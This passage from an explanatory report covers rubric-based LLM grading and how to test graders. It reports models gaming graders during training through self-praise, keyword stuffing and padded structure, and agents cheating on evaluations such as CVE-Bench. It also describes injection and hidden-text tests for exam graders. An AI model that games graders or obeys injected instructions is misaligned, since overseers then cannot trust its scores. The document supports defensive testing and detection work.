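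He and colleagues avoided this weakness with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the answer satisfies every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single confirmed trick therefore reduces the reward to 0. The trained model met every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met and 51.4% before training. However, the benchmark counts only answers that satisfy every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. This reward also teaches a model little when the model almost never satisfies the whole rubric. The benchmark's rubrics had between six and ten criteria on average, far fewer than the medical and science rubrics in the dropout experiments.

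Self-praise is a recurring trick that operators can anticipate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier case from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), in which models assured the grader that "the following advice is the most relevant". The planted bonuses in CHERRL also led models to habits that operators would be unlikely to think of banning in advance, such as closing with "feel free to ask". A ban on self-praise might not cover the outlines that Wang and colleagues found either.

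### Revising the rubric during training

Because nobody can foresee every trick, some methods add criteria as the model changes. The procedure of Rezaei and colleagues does the following at each training step:

1. The current model and an earlier version of it each answer the same prompt eight times.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
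3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with weights, and its instructions ask for criteria that distinguish helpful answers from those that game the system.
4. A second request removes duplicates, which typically leaves about eight new criteria.
5. The grader scores the answers with the original and the new criteria together, and the model trains on the result.

Suppose the model has begun to end its answers about the seasons with a paragraph on the phases of the moon. The original rubric has no criterion that covers this. An earlier version of the model doesn't add the paragraph, so comparing the two versions' answers shows the difference, and o3-mini can write a criterion such as "Stays on the question of what causes the seasons".

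Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum over the criteria in the rubric and others that it omits. Let $g_U$ be the update that training would make with the true quality, $g_R$ the update it makes with the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

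The first factor on the right measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The second is the sum of the absolute weights of everything the rubric leaves out. Adding a correct criterion lowers this sum, which tightens the bound on how far training can go wrong. The bound covers only omissions. It assumes that the verdicts on the listed criteria are right and that any added criterion is part of true quality.

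Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these growing rubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by people, both on held-out prompts and on public benchmarks. This is evidence that the added criteria were useful, but weaker evidence that they prevented gaming, because a general benchmark can improve for other reasons. The new criteria often concerned transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning, and a model can easily imitate some of these, as it did with headings and "Key context" sections. The method also needs many extra model calls at every step.

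Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work and *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses evolving rubrics to train models for research tasks, as arguing that a rubric written in advance misses failures that appear during training. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes a criterion with a loophole, which needs rewriting, from a rubric that doesn't cover a new behaviour, which needs another criterion. It identifies the problem by comparing an answer with an anchor, a reference answer that has a similar rubric score but much better quality. Rezaei and colleagues' method only adds criteria, so a criterion such as "mentions axial tilt" would stay in the rubric and keep rewarding the words alone.

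The operator can use code instead of the grader to check criteria that don't need a language model, such as a word limit or a ban on repeated text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code for every criterion that code can check and shows the grader only the context that each remaining criterion needs.

### Knowing when to stop

The training score does not show when a model starts to exploit its grader, and running a panel of stronger graders every few steps is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues instead look for exploitation with the self-internalization gap, which uses the model's own probabilities and requires no grader.

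At each test, the model sees a question with the rubric and writes ten answers that try to satisfy it. The program then calculates how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_n) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_n)\right]$$

Here $o_n$ is one of the $N$ answers ($N = 3{,}000$ for 300 questions). $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is the answer's average log-probability per token when the model sees only the question, and $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ is the same average when it also sees the rubric. The gap is normally negative, because the answers were written with the rubric and are less probable without it. It approaches zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

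Suppose a guided answer about the seasons has an average log-probability per token of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it. The gap is −0.5, so each token is on average about 61% as probable without the rubric ($e^{-0.5}$). If training shrinks the gap to −0.2, this figure rises to 82%. If the gap later widens again, the model's ordinary answers are moving away from what it would write if shown the rubric, even if the training score is still rising.

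In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Part of this is unsurprising, since any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in every run. With the weak grader, this happened midway through training, while the training score peaked at or near the end.

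Similar timing appeared in larger models that trained on medical prompts with the weak grader:

| Model | Panel's highest score | Gap closest to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Step 400 | Step 325 |

Stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training score. That stopping point was nearly the best, but the benefit was modest in these runs. The benefit could be larger where quality falls more steeply, as on ResearchQA in the dropout experiments, though nobody has tested the gap there.

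The gap could also shrink because the guided answers got worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade those answers throughout the two weak-grader runs. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either. Answers grew more with the weak grader than with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak grader.

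The gap can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the model's answers with answers that follow the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, so an operator who relied on it would have continued training, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers.

The operator also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which someone training the model normally has. The operator can recognise a peak only after it has passed, so they must save earlier versions of the model and return to one of them. The evidence comes from one family of models, with one run per set-up.

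### Matching the remedy to the problem

These remedies address different failures, so they complement one another more than they compete:

| Remedy | Grader errors | Rubric omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Makes errors on single criteria a less reliable source of reward | Adds nothing to the rubric and can temporarily remove a penalty |
| Evidence-based grading | Withholds credit for unsupported claims | No effect |
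| Criteria against gaming | Penalise remarks that mislead the grader | Cover only the faults the author has listed |
| Criteria added during training | New criteria depend on the same grader | Can cover faults as they appear |
| Self-internalization gap | Shows when training has stopped helping | No effect |

Only the two remedies that add criteria even partly address both problems, and both still need a grader that applies the added criteria correctly. Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether dropout helps with omissions, because Sonnet still graded the answers against rubrics. Those rubrics had different criteria from the ones used in training, which made the test harder than reusing the training rubric, but a comparison without a rubric, like Mahmoud and colleagues' test, would be more informative.

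None of these studies compares the remedies on the same model, prompts and grader, so their percentages can't be used to rank the remedies. The effort and computation each one requires are a better guide for now. Dropout requires a small change to the scoring code, and the gap requires some extra computation but no grader. A run that uses both can still reward long, inaccurate answers if the rubric never penalises them. The operator also needs to compare answers from saved versions of the model without using the rubric, and to add a criterion when the newer answers are worse in a way the score doesn't reflect.

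## Testing a grader before relying on it

An operator who has chosen a rubric, a model and some defences still doesn't know how well they work together. Published error rates come from other graders, prompts and texts, so the operator has to test the complete system, including the prompt, the exact model version, the scoring code and the program that cleans the files.

Suppose an exam board has 300 short science questions, one of them on the seasons. Each question has its own rubric, with criteria written as claims, and the pass mark is 0.6. The board wants to know whether the grader can mark the answers without a teacher.

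### The test plan

The board should decide which results would stop deployment before it sees any scores. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing thresholds for agreement with people in advance, and the same applies to attacks. Each set below has 300 texts, one per question:

| Test | Texts | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | Real answers with a mark agreed by a panel of teachers, and a separate mark from one more teacher | The grader makes more pass-fail errors than the single teacher |
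| Repeated grading | The same answers, unchanged | More than 6 of 300 switch between pass and fail |
| Blank and generic answers | A blank page, "I don't know", or a sentence that only announces an answer | Any text passes |
| Bare keyword lists | The rubric's terms without a statement | Any text passes |
| Correct terms in false statements | "Axial tilt has no effect on the angle of sunlight, and both hemispheres have summer together" | Any text passes |
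| Hidden text | Weak answers with correct sentences hidden in the file | Any hidden sentence reaches the grader after cleaning, or cleaning removes visible content |
| Test instructions | Weak answers with a visible instruction at the beginning, middle or end, in several languages | Any text passes, or scores rise clearly more often than they do by chance |

Every text in the last five rows should fail. The first row covers only the final decision, so the board also needs the agreement statistics for individual criteria.

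A grader that rejects most worthless answers can still fail this plan. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* replaced real answers with fixed texts such as "solution", and its grader rejected more than 90% of them. The paper calls this a strong defence, but an error rate near 10% would almost certainly stop deployment under this plan.

The board should grade the files that contain hidden text both before and after cleaning. If the hidden text doesn't raise scores before cleaning, unchanged scores afterward are no evidence that the cleaner works. Searching the cleaned text for the hidden sentences is therefore a safer test. Any hidden sentence that remains is a software fault to fix, however small its effect on the score.

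A tester can add a harmless instruction to the text being graded, telling the grader to give full marks and include an unusual word in its explanation. Models rarely mention an injected instruction, so the tester can look for the word to see whether the grader obeyed, then check the score to see whether obeying changed the grade.

Software can produce some of these texts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program from RAND that reverses, paraphrases, lengthens or reformats answers and then tests a grader on them. People still have to check the altered texts. In the paper, reviewers accepted those for three benchmarks unchanged, but had to edit 14 of 16 records in which the program had tried to make an AI agent break a rule.

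The whole plan takes about 3,000 gradings. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch measured, and with four criteria per question, these would cost about $2 to $50, far less than the human marking.

### How many texts are enough

If a grader wrongly passes a share $p$ of texts of some kind, the chance of seeing no wrong pass in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

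$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a grader wrongly passes none of 300 test texts, its true rate of wrong passes could still be anywhere from zero to about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate uses the rule of three, which is common in medical research. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for events. For a grader, this means the bound only applies to texts like those in the test.

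A single success raises the bound to about 1.6%, so a ceiling of 1% leaves no room for error in a test of this size. Larger tests can allow some:

| Wrong passes allowed | Trials needed for a 1% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The board has to choose the row beforehand. Adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the bound invalid.

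Small tests can also reject good graders. A grader with a true error rate of 0.1% would wrongly pass at least one of 300 texts 26% of the time. If it had that rate on all four kinds of text where a single wrong pass stops deployment, the plan would reject it 70% of the time. Testing 628 texts of each kind and allowing up to two wrong passes per kind would reduce that chance to about 10%.

Grading the same text again doesn't count as another trial. If the board writes 60 keyword lists and grades each five times, it has 300 gradings but only 60 texts, so a clean result supports an upper bound of about 5%. Qin and colleagues had a similar problem, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of their 45 hard tasks. Attacks exploited 63.3% of these 270 rubrics. Treating all 270 as independent would give an interval of about 58% to 69%. The published interval, which allows for the grouping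 by task, is 53.7% to 73.0%, about as wide as 96 independent rubrics would give.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, recommend statistical models that separate such sources of variation. Whatever method it uses, the board should state what its interval covers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises. An interval from repeated gradings of one answer doesn't show how the grader will do on a new question.

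The bound should also be calculated for each subgroup. Three positions and four languages make twelve combinations, so 300 test instructions leave only 25 for each. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 1% for all 300 together but 11% for any one combination, and a pupil can choose the combination the grader resists least. A 1% bound for every combination would take about 3,600 texts.

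### Subtracting the noise

Some scores also rise by chance when the grader marks the same answer again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes part of this variation to how providers batch requests.

The board can measure this by grading each weak answer three times: once as a baseline, once unchanged, and once with the test instruction. If $a$ is the share of scores that rise above the baseline with the instruction and $c$ the share that rise without it, the estimated effect is $a - c$, with an approximate 95% interval of

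$$a - c \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

The formula treats the two shares as independent. Since they come from the same answers, a paired test will usually be more precise.

Skipping the subtraction can produce a false finding. The RAND team reports that changes in layout harmed graders more than paraphrasing did, but its results on school essays are no evidence that layout matters. On these essays, marked from 1 to 6, four graders gave the expected mark on average 37.5% of the time when the essay was unchanged, 35% to 52.5% after three kinds of layout change, and 60% after paraphrasing. With only ten essays per test, these figures are also very imprecise.

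### An invented test, worked through to a decision

All the results in this table are invented. After the first round, the board changed the system and tested it again with new texts.

| Test | First round (invented) | Second round (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: pass-fail errors | Grader 8, teacher 9 | Grader 14, teacher 10: stop |
| Unchanged answers that switched between pass and fail | 4 | 5 |
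| Blank and generic answers that passed | 0 | 0 |
| Bare keyword lists that passed | 0 | 0 |
| False statements that passed | 4: stop | 0 |
| Hidden sentences that reached the grader | 0 | 0 |
| Answers with test instructions that passed | 0 | 0 |
| Scores that rose, with and without the instruction | 27 and 12: stop | 14 and 12 |

There are two reasons to stop after the first round. First, four of 300 false statements passed (1.3%, with an upper bound of about 3%). Second, the test instructions raised 9% of scores, while only 4% rose on unchanged answers. None of these answers reached the pass mark, but the difference of 5 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 8.9) is unlikely to be due to chance.

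The board then adds a rule that negated statements earn no credit and moves the rubric into the system message, away from the pupil's text. In the second round, no false statement passes. The extra score from test instructions falls to 0.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 3.9, so the board can no longer detect an effect, although a small one may remain.

However, the stricter rule has a drawback. Teachers passed 180 of the 300 ordinary answers and failed 120. The grader fails 12 answers that should have passed and passes 2 that should have failed. It makes 14 errors, more than the teacher's 10, so the board can't let it mark alone.

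The board can still use the grader to pass answers, with a teacher marking every answer it fails. The grader fails 130 of the 300, so teachers mark 57% fewer answers. If they make errors on 3.3% of these, as the single teacher did on the whole set, they will make about four errors. Adding the grader's two wrong passes brings the total to about six, compared with ten for a teacher working alone. The true total may be higher, because the answers the grader fails probably include more of the hard cases. The board therefore starts with one exam and audits the passes.

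### Writers who adapt

The 1% bound applies to a single text of the same kind as the test texts, not to repeated attempts by a writer who keeps changing the text to fool the grader. If each new version independently had a 1% chance of fooling it, a writer with 100 scored attempts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then reuse it or pass it on.

Graders that pass standard tests can fail on new texts. *Know Thy Judge* examined models that judge whether a reply is harmful. Changing the style of the replies raised the share of harmful replies the models missed by up to 24 percentage points, and deliberate attacks fooled some of the models every time.

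Tuning the prompt on a fixed set of texts makes that set even less informative. An operator who rewords the prompt until the test texts fail has shown only that those texts fail. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. With that split, a final test of 300 texts would require 1,000 to 1,500 texts in total, but the Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size usually matters more.

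The board could keep three sets:

- An open set, for developing the prompt and checking every change.
- A secret set, which the people who write the prompt never see, for the decision to deploy.
- A new set each term, from someone who knows the current system and tries to beat it.

Once the board has used a secret text to fix a fault, it should move that text to the open set and replace it with a new secret one. NIST applies the same principle in a testing programme launched in 2026, which runs models on data withheld from their developers. Secrecy is harder with a commercial grader because the vendor receives every text, so the board should check how long the vendor keeps the texts.

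The person writing the new set needs feedback, as a real attacker would. The board could allow 50 scored attempts on each of 20 questions and record how many questions are successfully attacked and how many attempts each success takes. If a trick works on several questions, the board should not deploy the grader. After launch, the board can slow the search for tricks by limiting resubmissions and delaying the publication of scores.

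### Reading the records for cheating

Readers can't tell from a score alone how a text earned it. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. Keyword stuffing is an example of what they call grader gaming, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They distinguish this from solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer.

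CAISI searched the logs of its past AI agent tests, which record what each agent wrote and did, for cheating. On CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw, and the scoring program checks for the effect, such as a server that stops responding. Several models instead overwhelmed the server with data. The program, like a keyword criterion, checked for a sign of success that didn't require the intended skill. This kind of cheating produced a successful result in 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. On two other benchmarks, the published rates for each kind of cheating were between 0.1% and 0.3%.

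People checked every reported case, but CAISI says the search may have missed others, so these rates are lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. On one benchmark, every model tested tried at least once to guess the secret answer, but no guess succeeded.

Such low rates make spot checks unreliable. A reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has a 99% chance of finding at least one case if the rate is 4.8%, but only a 26% chance if it is 0.3%. CAISI therefore uses language models to read all the transcripts and people to check what they flag. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how to set this up, and the exam board could adapt the method:

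1. Start with a reviewer that flags too much. It could flag every high-scoring answer that differs from a teacher's model answer.
2. Give it the model answer, along with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.
3. Have it cite the place in the record, so that a person can check the flag quickly.
4. Run several reviewer models and read the cases where they disagree, since these often expose an unclear rule.
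5. Save the human decisions and use them to test later versions of the reviewer.

The reviewer can also follow an injected instruction, so it needs the same tests as the grader. The board should count flags by question. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were flawed. Many flags on the seasons question would be a reason to repair its rubric before suspecting the pupils.

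NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This standard makes sense for deciding whether a score is valid, but not for accusing a pupil of cheating.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* announces a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute on building and validating such reviewers, with case studies in Inspect Scout, an open-source program.

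### After launch

Pupils may appeal an unfair fail but not an undeserved pass, so human audits should randomly sample passes and fails separately. If re-marking 300 random passes each term finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among that term's passes is about 1%.

An audit also allows the board to correct a reported pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two figures from human-marked answers: sensitivity, the share of deserved passes that the grader awards, and specificity, the share of deserved fails. If the grader passes a share $\hat{p}$, the corrected share is

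$$\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the invented second round, sensitivity was 168/180 (93.3%) and specificity 118/120 (98.3%). If the grader alone then passed 55% of answers in a later exam, the corrected figure would be about 58%. This correction is valid only while both error rates stay the same. If pupils learn to exploit the grader, specificity falls and the old correction overestimates the pass rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes a related point about benchmarks, where using the same correction for different models needs justification.

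Between audits, a second grader from another model family can mark a sample, and the board should watch for changes in how often the two disagree. If they disagree on 30 of 1,000 answers one term and 70 of 1,000 the next, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding graders doesn't always reduce errors. In the RAND tests on agent records, the best group of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the best single grader.

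The board can also track the length of answers and the number of rubric terms per 100 words for each question. Both may rise for good reasons, such as teachers starting to teach the terms. It is a warning sign if the grader's scores rise along with either measure and the teachers' audit marks don't rise to match.

If the model is updated, the board should repeat the whole test plan with new secret texts. A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name, for example by compressing it to save computation. To detect such changes, the board can regrade the same 300 saved answers every week. In the invented tests, four or five switched between pass and fail by chance. If 15 switch one week, something has probably changed, and the board should pause automatic grading until it finds out what. It can do so only if it has kept the grader's full replies and recorded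 the model version, provider, settings and code version for each run.

### How much human review the stakes require

The tolerable error rate depends on how many people the grader marks and how a wrong mark affects them. Suppose a licensing body examines 10,000 candidates and will accept at most five undeserved passes from a particular trick. A trick that works 1% of the time produces one undeserved pass if 100 candidates try it, and 100 if all 10,000 do. To guard against the latter case, the body would need an upper bound of 0.05% on the trick's success rate, which requires testing 6,000 different texts without a single success. At that point, having people mark the exam is more sensible.

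*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* likewise advises against using a language model as the final certifier in high-stakes decisions. A reasonable scale might be:

| Use | Human review |
|---|---|
| Practice quiz | A random audit each term, and a person to answer complaints |
| Benchmark or training reward | People read a random sample and the highest-scoring texts, without the rubric |
| School exam that counts towards a grade | Teachers mark every fail, every flagged answer and a random sample of passes |
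| Leaving exam or professional licence | A person marks every answer, and the grader serves only as a second check |

When people can review only part of the work, answers with unstable verdicts are a good place to start. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* graded each answer ten times and left it to a person if too few of the verdicts agreed. On yes-no grades, a stricter threshold cut the share that the model graded from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%. These figures imply that the model had been right on only about half of the answers that the stricter threshold passed to people. But it was still wrong on 19% of the answers it continued to grade, so the random audit has to include answers with consistent verdicts too.
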